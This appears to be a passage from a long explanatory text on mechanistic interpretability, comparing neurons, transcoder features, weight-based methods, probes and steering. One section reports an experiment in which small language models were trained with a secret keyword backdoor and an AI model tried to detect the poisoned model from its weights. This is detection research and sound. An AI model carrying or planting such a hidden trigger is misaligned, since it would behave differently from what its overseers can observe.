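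Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both its directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model they tested, which has 1 billion parameters, only 5.9% of transcoder features were neuron features, but these accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. In the early layers of the models they examined most closely, neuron features accounted for almost none of the activations.

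Neuron features were also more stable. Two transcoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points often learn different features. The table shows how many features had a close match in a second training run, for the smallest and largest transcoders in one comparison.

| Total features | Matched in second run | Neuron features | Neuron features matched in second run |
|---|---|---|---|
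| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of the neuron features appeared in both runs, compared with about 9% of the other features in the smaller transcoder and 1% in the larger one. But about half of the recurring features in the larger transcoder were not neuron features, so the paper's summary that only neuron features recur is too strong.

Neuron features also differ somewhat from the neurons they match. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron, but the strength of the neuron's activation predicted very well whether the feature was active. A neuron feature therefore behaves much like its neuron with a higher threshold, which discards the weaker activations.

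The mixing is worst in these weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a test that counts a unit as having one meaning if its examples are easy to tell apart from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range. The activations from the whole range formed several groups, each of which made sense on its own.

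Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, used these differences to edit a model more precisely. They linked concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation, and changed the neuron only when its activation was in the relevant range. This damaged other concepts and the model's general performance much less than suppressing the whole neuron did, which suggests that at least some neurons represent different concepts at different activation strengths.

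### What each kind of unit misses

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how well neurons and transcoder features can stand in for a whole MLP layer. They kept only the strongest neuron activations and measured two kinds of error. Reconstruction error is how far the simplified layer's output is from the original output. Replacement error is how much the model's predictions change when the simplified layer replaces the original.

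Without any correction, the reduced set of neurons in Gemma 3 4B had high replacement error and high reconstruction error. After the researchers trained one matrix to adjust the neurons' combined output, replacement error fell below that of the transcoders, but reconstruction error stayed much higher than theirs. Some of what transcoders capture therefore seems to matter little to the model's predictions. But the neurons had lower replacement error than the transcoders only with the trained correction, so the comparison was not quite with the original network's unmodified neurons.

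Transcoders were much better than neurons at finding specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers took the feature and the neuron that best identified it and checked whether each fired on the phrase in its strongest example. Transcoder features did so for 75.6% of phrases and neurons for almost none. Yet the neurons averaged 0.988 on the usual measure of how well a signal separates two classes, where 1 is perfect, so a neuron can help detect a phrase without standing for it.

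More neurons might help. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons than the ordinary models, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

Studies also disagree about whether neurons are good enough units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through individual MLP neurons and found that neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so describing a circuit in neurons doesn't require a longer list of units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and easier to understand explanations than neurons did.

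The two results could both be right, because they concern different networks and compare neurons with different alternatives. AlexNet may spread its representations across neurons more than recent language models do. The studies also measured different things, and a small circuit for one task can be accurate without covering everything a layer represents.

### Readable parts and complete explanations

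Researchers may be able to interpret individual neurons and still not know how a model recalls a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, but no single neuron held it, and a list of related concepts doesn't by itself explain how the model combines them into the right answer.

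Nanda's other objection is about these combinations. Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. According to HeadTopics, he also thinks a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect.

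The small symmetry network from 1986 already had this problem in a harmless form, since no single weight encoded symmetry. Similarly, knowing what every neuron responds to would not tell us what a network does with several of them at once. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, not counting larger groups or other layers.

Cammarata is more optimistic because explaining one neuron limits what the neurons around it could plausibly be doing. Cammarata compares this to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword in the passages thezvi quotes. He also argues that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. He further suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms could be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this claim highly speculative.

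Neurons can be useful before anyone has fully explained them. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for detecting harmful text without training a new classifier. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These tests show that neurons can carry usable information about a property, but a neuron doesn't have to represent that property alone to do so.

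Only part of this evidence has been peer reviewed. Arora and colleagues presented their circuit study as a poster at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Cammarata's essay had not been peer reviewed when HeadTopics reported on it. Goodfire published both the essay and its companion paper, and Cammarata is an author of both, so the paper is not an independent check on the essay. Shone and Dunlap worked separately, through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and reached a similar conclusion about strong effects in context. However, their 1% figure comes from a different measurement, so it can't confirm the 90% from the Qwen3 audit.

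## Reading features from the weights

The weights determine how neurons combine, and anyone who has the network can look them up. But as with the curve detectors, a weight means little until we know what the neurons at both ends detect. If the first detects fur and the second detects dogs, a positive weight is a small piece of evidence about how the network recognizes dogs.

The size of a weight is partly arbitrary. If you multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network's output stays the same, so the same outgoing connection could have a weight of 0.5 or 0.05. A gated neuron's up and down weights can be rescaled in the same way.

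*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, in which the weights are the instructions and the neurons are unnamed variables. At the time, researchers often looked at the first-layer weights of image models but rarely at the weights between hidden layers. The paper's method for InceptionV1 has four steps.

### Labels, large weights and factors

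The first step is to label the neurons at both ends of a connection. Voss and colleagues mostly used optimized pictures as automatic variable names, like the pictures that showed what the curve detectors respond to.

The second step is to choose which weights to look at. The grid of weights between any two neurons is easy to plot, but there are too many pairs to plot them all, so Voss and colleagues usually picked the pairs with the largest weights. They didn't know how much of the network's behaviour depended on the many small weights. In the one-layer language model that Turner and colleagues studied, a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it mattered.

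The third step is to factor the weights, which means finding a few patterns that can be combined to approximate them. This worked well for high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond where fine texture meets a smoother area. Voss and colleagues factored the weights from an earlier layer to six of these detectors. Two factors explained much of the structure, one for high frequencies (fine texture) and one for low frequencies.

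Each factor is a mixture of several earlier neurons. The five largest contributions range from 0.55 to 0.93 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.34 to 0.44 in the low-frequency one. The six detectors combine the same two factors in different spatial arrangements, so a reader can understand them without interpreting each weight separately.

Factoring has drawbacks too. A factor can mix unrelated things, just as a neuron can. Because the activation function acts on neurons rather than factors, it is harder to work out what the network does with a factor next. And if each neuron has its own set of factors, combining the results into a picture of the whole network is difficult.

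The fourth step is to multiply the weights through intermediate layers, which gives virtual weights. Voss and colleagues, who call them expanded weights, replaced each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one, or ignored it, and calculated the gradient of the later neuron with respect to the earlier ones. This can reveal a simpler pattern. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 gets its strongest input from five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Multiplying back one more layer shows that together the five detect an absence of colour in the centre of the patch.

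### When multiplied weights cancel

The fourth step fails for boundary detectors. These neurons respond to a texture change in either direction because they receive input from both high-to-low and low-to-high detectors.

A simplified version has two inputs, l and r, which measure fine texture on the left and right:

high-to-low = ReLU(2l − 2r)

low-to-high = ReLU(2r − 2l)

boundary = high-to-low + low-to-high

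The virtual weight from l to the boundary detector is the sum of its two paths, 2 through the first detector and −2 through the second, which is 0. The virtual weight from r is also 0. The table compares what the neuron does with what these weights predict.

| Fine texture | High-to-low | Low-to-high | Boundary detector | Prediction from virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
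| Left only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fine texture on the left raises the boundary detector's activation from 0 to 2 if the right side is smooth, and lowers it from 2 to 0 if the right side already has fine texture. Both effects are strong, but multiplying the weights averages them, so the texture appears to have no influence. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in InceptionV1, where a texture neuron two layers back strongly influences the detectors that feed a boundary neuron, yet has almost no virtual weight to the boundary neuron.

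The simplified circuit for dog heads has the same form, so its virtual weights would cancel too. Both computations depend on the ReLU, and multiplying the matrices leaves it out.

One remedy Voss and colleagues suggest is to calculate the gradient for a particular image, which would be 2 for l when only the high-to-low detector fires and −2 when only the other one does. Another is to find the largest gradient that any input could produce. These methods distinguish the two cases, but their results depend on an input as well as on the weights.

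### Three later approaches

Later methods try to improve the units, the weights or the network itself.

| | Weights between learned features | Parameter decomposition | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A trained model and its transcoders | A trained model and data | Data for training a new model |
| Procedure | Trace strong connections back to tokens, then check the tokens | Split the weight matrices into simple parts | Set almost all weights to zero during training, then prune |
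| Result | Descriptions for 25% to 59% of features | Interpretable parts of a 67-million-parameter model | Circuits about 16 times smaller |
| Main failure | Features that depend on context | Circuits that are in use on every input | Pruned circuits that may differ from what the model does |

### Connections between learned features

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, replace neurons with transcoder features and read the weights between those. An earlier feature contributes to a later one in the same position by

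a (d·e)

where a is the earlier feature's activation, d is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and e is the direction that the later feature reads. (This leaves out the effects of normalization and of the layers in between.) Only a depends on the text. If d·e is 1.5, an activation of 2 contributes 3 and an activation of 0 contributes nothing, but the connection of 1.5 is always there.

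Their method, WeightLens, uses these fixed connections to describe each feature by the tokens that activate it:

1. It compares the feature's input direction with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens whose scores are far above average, by at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2.
2. It finds features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and adds the tokens that describe them.
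3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and discards those that don't activate the feature.

Because of the third step, WeightLens doesn't rely on weights alone, although it needs no dataset or language model to write the descriptions. The check is necessary because it is hard to tell from a connection's size whether the connection is meaningful or is noise, such as an interference weight.

At least one token passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. For features that respond to particular tokens, the descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those from methods that collect a feature's strongest activations. However, the activation-based descriptions were better at covering everything that made a feature fire.

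WeightLens fails when a feature depends on context. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma fires when the text refers back to something already mentioned, often with words such as "this", "former" and "latter". No token activates it reliably, so a list of tokens can't describe it. Context-dependent features were especially common in that layer. The features WeightLens couldn't describe also tended to get poor activation-based descriptions, so some may be hard to put into words by any method.

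Another risk is that these weights partly reflect the transcoder rather than the original model. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, may learn a shortcut that the original model doesn't use. If feature A activates B and B activates C, the transcoder can represent A as activating C directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

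### Splitting the parameters

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own parameters into components instead of using a substitute network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes the aim as finding components that add up to the original parameters and are as simple as possible, with most of them unnecessary on any given input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

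W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U. For example, if V is (1, 0) and U is (3, 1), the input (2, 5) has a strength of 2 along V, so the subcomponent outputs 2 × (3, 1) = (6, 2). The input (0, 5) has a strength of 0 along V, so removing the subcomponent doesn't change the matrix's output for that input. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pentagon network's matrix has only two rows, but it could have five subcomponents, one for each feature.

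Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method uses training to search for one whose parts correspond to separate computations. For each input, it estimates which subcomponents the model's output depends on, removes others, and checks whether the output stays the same.

Cancellation can also cause problems here. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing only one would change the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the unnecessary subcomponents can be removed in any combination, fully or partly.

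Nobody can test every combination, and the successive methods differ mainly in how they deal with this. The first was attribution-based parameter decomposition. Stochastic parameter decomposition followed in 2025 and tries random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues report decomposing in full has four layers and 67 million parameters. Before that, researchers had applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 Small but not to a full language model. Bushnaq and colleagues report that most subcomponents were interpretable, and that VPD gave a better trade-off between using few parts and reproducing the model's output than transcoders did.

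VPD also works on attention layers, which have been difficult for methods based on activations. One subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues studied responds to forms of verbs such as "to be", and it interacts with another to detect "it" followed by one of these verbs. Many subcomponents were spread across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only parts of them. The researchers also edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which directly tested whether they understood that part of the model.

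VPD depends on different inputs needing different parts of the model. *Interpreting language model parameters*, the LessWrong post that announced VPD, acknowledges that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position in every text. It is also not yet known whether VPD works on models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

### Models with mostly zero weights

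A more drastic option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

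For one study, researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has only nine connections:

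1. One neuron in an early MLP layer fires on both single and double quotation marks. Another is positive for double ones and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and two attention channels involved have 41 connections in total, so most of the connections are unrelated to this task. There are still few enough to inspect one by one.

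Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a second checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.15, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the circuit correctly closes two. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit incorrectly closes one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found that the full model made it on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

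Sparse training is very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They have not yet been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense models to help explain the dense ones, but those results are preliminary.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three English tasks. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that pruning can produce circuits that don't match what the model really does:

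- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It was right more than 95% of the time with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".
- In the original model, an attention head focused on the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token.
- Some nodes changed their roles. One responded to men's names in the original model and to women's names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.
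- Some circuits failed on new examples that the original model handled well.

The last problem came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong.

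A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suspects that cancellation is again the cause. A method that can remove many parts at once can remove important parts whose effects happen to cancel, leaving a small circuit that works for the wrong reason.

Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. He also set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages, which he thinks may give more faithful but larger circuits. His results therefore don't show that the circuit for quotation marks is wrong, especially as Gao and colleagues checked its parts by hand, but they show that small size, readability and good accuracy aren't enough evidence that a circuit is faithful. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether individual weights make sense across the full range of training text, instead of on a chosen task.

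### Logical formulas from signs

For some small networks, the signs of the weights are enough to reveal the features. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks on logical formulas and sorted the weights into positive, negative and zero. One formula had 16 variables in eight pairs and was true if both members of any pair were true:

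(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR … OR (x₁ AND x₁₄)

The network had 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. Adler and colleagues call the set of neurons that computes a feature its code. For "x₃ AND x₁₁", the code is neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Both variables have positive weights to all six neurons, and each neuron has a negative bias. If we round the weights to 1 and the biases to −1, each neuron in the code computes

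ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1)

which is 1 only if both variables are true.

The codes overlap. Neuron 4, for example, belongs to the codes of four pairs. The variables x₃ and x₄ are not a pair, but they share neurons 0 and 4, which therefore fire when both are true. Neuron 3 helps correct this because it has a negative weight to the output. Its weights from x₃ and x₄ are both positive, whereas its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs. The table uses rounded weights of 1 and −1, with no bias on neuron 3, and includes only these neurons.

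| True variables | Neurons of the code that fire | Their contribution | Contribution of neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0, 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The weights from two paired variables have the same sign on neurons that raise the output and usually opposite signs on neurons that lower it, so the formula can be recovered from the first-layer weights alone. Adler and colleagues ignored the signs and matched each variable with the one whose weights were most similar in size. This almost always gave the whole formula if the network had seen enough data to learn it well.

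The network could have used one neuron per pair, since it had twice as many neurons as pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest that it didn't because many more solutions use overlapping codes, so training is more likely to find one of them.

The matching procedure works because the researchers already knew that the formula consisted of pairs. Most of their evidence also comes from networks with one hidden layer and true-or-false inputs. In a language model, nobody knows in advance what kind of formula to look for, or whether there is one.

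### Language models as readers

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, could tell from a small network's raw weights what the network had learned. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the test with four networks that play simple video games. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts. With the weights shuffled, neither model did better than chance.

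The first layer's weights reveal much about the game the network was trained on. Each input to this layer stands for one kind of object in one cell of a 10 × 10 grid. If that object never appears in that cell, the weights from that input get no gradient and keep their small starting values. People can therefore read a plot of the weights' sizes almost as a map of the game.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra identified where things were on the board but missed most of the rules. For instance, it identified Whac-A-Mole in all three attempts but incorrectly inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stay still to hit it.

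In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Opus received all the weights as text and had no tools, so it couldn't run the network or write code.

| Trained on | Opus 5.5's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | CIFAR-10 | 90% and 92% |
| CIFAR-10, outputs in a new order | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
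| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled afterwards | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% and 85% |
| Cats and dogs | Right once, wrong once | 35% and 30% |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10, three times | 45% to 60% |
| SAT-6 (satellite images) | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

In the reordered network, the most informative case, Opus 5.5 correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 together, which it could only have learned from the weights. These outputs were for vehicles, but it gave them the names of the animals that normally have those positions in CIFAR-10. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. In the satellite network, it found a feature for green that favoured the output for trees, but it called that output "frog".

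The weights showed which outputs were similar, and the model seems to have supplied their meanings from memory. Voss and colleagues started with this same labelling problem. Most of Ahmed's tests were single runs, and it may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights without a calculator.

Language models seem to read weights better when they have tools. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), they can analyse the weights with code but can't run the network. Ten of the tasks involve reading weights, such as finding attention heads that copy earlier text. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928, Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.470. The tasks differ from Ahmed's, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the tools.

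How easily features can be read from weights depends as much on the network as on the reader. Astra can also write a network's weights directly, and its network for the game Breakout has only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate this network into ordinary code without running the network. Both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The network was written from a plan that gave each neuron a purpose, but the neurons in a trained network may not each have one.

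### Inputs that nobody has tried

A network's weights determine what it would do on any input, including those nobody has tried, whereas activations are available only for inputs that someone has run. If a language model writes gibberish after one secret keyword, its activations on ordinary text may look normal, but its parameters must encode the response to the keyword.

Goworek and colleagues trained small language models with such a keyword and gave Astra the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one as text. Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training, but in only 7 out of 10 when they came at the end, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or worked out what the keyword did. Its main clue was that training had changed the vectors for some rare tokens in the poisoned model but not in the clean one.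 Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

Weights alone also don't show which of their possible effects occur on real data. Suppose a feature needs a total input of 5 to fire, and its largest weight contributes 4. This weight can help the feature fire only when other inputs supply the remaining 1 at the same time. That could happen in every sentence or never, and the weight would be the same.

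Researchers can measure a connection's typical contribution by averaging it over a large body of text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that when researchers at Anthropic did this for transcoder features, the averages often differed greatly from the raw weights. The averages also depend on the text used. If a connection is activated only by a secret keyword, and the text doesn't contain that keyword, the connection's average contribution is zero.

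## What activations show about the features a model has

The weights can encode a response that never appears in the activations on a given set of texts. Researchers can also decode from the activations a property that the network itself never computes. To tell such cases apart, we need to ask separately whether a feature is decodable from the activations, encoded in the parameters, active on a particular input, and used by later parts of the network.

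### Three small networks

Suppose three networks each take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are either 0 or 1. The feature in question is "both on".

Network A has one hidden ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and 1, a bias of −1.5 and an output weight of 2:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

output = 2a

The neuron's activation is 0.5 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three inputs, so the output is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

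Network B has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, which copy x₁ and x₂ to two separate outputs. Network C is the same as A except that its output weight is 0. Its neuron still fires for (1, 1), but its output is always 0.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. For B, a probe can predict "both on" perfectly with the rule

h₁ + h₂ > 1.5

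The table shows which claims about "both on" hold in each network when the input is (1, 1).

| Claim | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded | Yes | No | Yes |
| Active | Yes | No | Yes |
| Used | Yes | No | No |

Network A computes whether both inputs are on. For B, the probe does this computation, using the same weights and threshold as A's neuron.

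B does not encode the feature, even though h₁ + h₂ is 2 when both inputs are on and at most 1 otherwise. The sum rises by 1 for each input that comes on, and B treats the step from 1 to 2 the same as the step from 0 to 1. The probe detects the feature by applying its own threshold between 1 and 2.

Real networks also contain information that their task doesn't require. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which probes recovered linguistic properties from models whose training task didn't need them. It also cites evidence that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, neuroscientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

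### Silent neurons and changing labels

If network A receives only the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), its neuron never fires, because the pre-activation is always −1.5 or −0.5. Someone with only these activations might conclude that the neuron was dead. A probe couldn't learn "both on" from them, because every example would have the same label. Removing the neuron wouldn't change the output on these inputs either. But the parameters still encode the feature, and the neuron would fire if the network received (1, 1).

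The choice of inputs also influences what a researcher would call the neuron.

| Inputs in the dataset | When A's neuron fires | Natural label |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Only on (1, 1) | "Both on" |
| Only those with x₂ on | Whenever x₁ is on | "x₁ on" |
| Only those with x₁ on | Whenever x₂ is on | "x₂ on" |
| All except (1, 1) | Never | None |

The weights are the same in every row. Each label correctly predicts the neuron's activations in its own dataset, and "x₁ on" would pass a test on new examples if x₂ were on in all of them.

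Language-model neurons have shown this problem too. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Shone and Dunlap cite that study when they list the problem among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

Researchers also usually label sparse autoencoder features by having a language model read the passages that activate each one. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such labels rest entirely on activations in samples of text, so they don't depend on what the feature does to the model's output.

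Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet using openly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but had difficulty distinguishing features on similar themes. An autoencoder has a fixed number of features and no limit on how similar they can be, so two features can each make sense on their own without differing clearly from each other.

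The coffee feature in the title shows how a label can be wrong. "Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters, so such a feature might partly detect spelling. If 99 out of 100 words beginning with "coff" in a sample are "coffee", the label "coffee" would be right for almost all of them. Testing the feature on "coffin" and "espresso" would be more informative than testing it on another thousand uses of "coffee", because a pure spelling feature would fire on "coffin" and a feature for the drink would fire on "espresso".

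A feature can also be present when no single neuron seems to represent it. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and decisions. Researchers could still decode what an animal's task involved after excluding every neuron that individually responded to it. The remaining neurons carried the information together, much as several neurons in InceptionV1 represented curves that no single neuron detected.

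### Controls for probes

A probe can predict a property accurately because the network has already computed it, or because the probe is powerful enough to compute it. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to distinguish these cases. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

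The small networks are simple enough that we can calculate this exactly. There are 16 ways to label four inputs "yes" or "no". A probe that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of B's two activations can reproduce 14 of them. It fails only on XOR and its opposite, where it gets three of the four inputs right.

A probe on A's single neuron can reproduce only four of the 16 labellings: "both on", its opposite, "always" and "never". The neuron's activation is the same for three of the inputs, so the probe has to give those three the same answer.

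| | Labellings reproduced | Accuracy on "both on" | Average accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on A | 4 of 16 | 100% | 81.25% | 18.75 points |
| Probe on B | 14 of 16 | 100% | 96.9% | 3.1 points |

Both probes are perfect on the real task, but the result is much stronger evidence of a feature in A's case, because B's low selectivity suggests that the probe could have found almost any pattern in those activations.

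High selectivity still wouldn't show that a network uses the feature. C's neuron has the same activations as A's, so a probe on it would have the same selectivity.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for refusals, where a language model declines a request. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as whether the request mentions weapons, that influences both these activations and the refusal.

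### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A randomly initialized network has learned nothing, so any score it gets on a test of interpretability must come from something other than learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks as a baseline for sparse autoencoders. They worked with language models from the Pythia family that had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

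- the trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a model randomized in the same way, except for the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of every token, even when the same token occurred twice

The last version was a control that they expected to score no better than chance.

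For each version, the researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the stream has entries, and 32 could be active at once. They then sampled 100 features per autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write a description of each. To score a description, they marked tokens in a passage and asked the same model whether the marks were in the right places for that feature.

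In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Common measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations were also broadly similar for the two versions. The scores differed more clearly in small models, where randomized versions scored relatively low. This fits a 2023 study of one-layer transformers, in which scores of a similar kind distinguished trained models from random ones.

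A random network can produce such features because it gives each token in the vocabulary its own fixed vector, even if that vector is random. The word "coffee" therefore enters the network the same way every time, and random layers may change its vector without making it unrecognizable. An autoencoder can then find a direction on which "coffee" stands out. The description "the word coffee" would be accurate, although the network has learned nothing about coffee. In the control, "coffee" gets a different vector each time, so there is no such direction to find.

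Heap and colleagues tested how simple the features were by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that fires on only one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. Features in randomized models tended to have lower entropy and did not become more complex with depth.

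Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction. The control had high entropy throughout because its features fired on tokens with no pattern. The evidence of learning is stronger when a feature both fires on many different tokens and has an accurate description than when only one of these is true.

Two objections limit what we can conclude from the experiment. First, a random network does carry information about its input, so an autoencoder that finds token features there may be describing the network correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. They criticize people who treat a high average score as evidence of learned computation. Second, averages over 100 features can hide differences between individual features, and Heap and colleagues say that some features in trained models clearly come from learning.

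The type of data may also matter. Earlier work on chess found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In text, many concepts correspond to rare words, so a network can separate the concepts just by keeping the words apart. A chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, depends on the relative positions of several pieces.

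Tigges and colleagues used random directions in a trained model as their baseline, which tests whether neurons are special within that model. Using an untrained model as the baseline tests whether the result requires training.

### Steering

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. One way is to steer the model, either with the feature's direction or by fixing the feature's activation at a chosen value. Ronge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers fixed a transport infrastructure feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at five times its highest normal activation. When they asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

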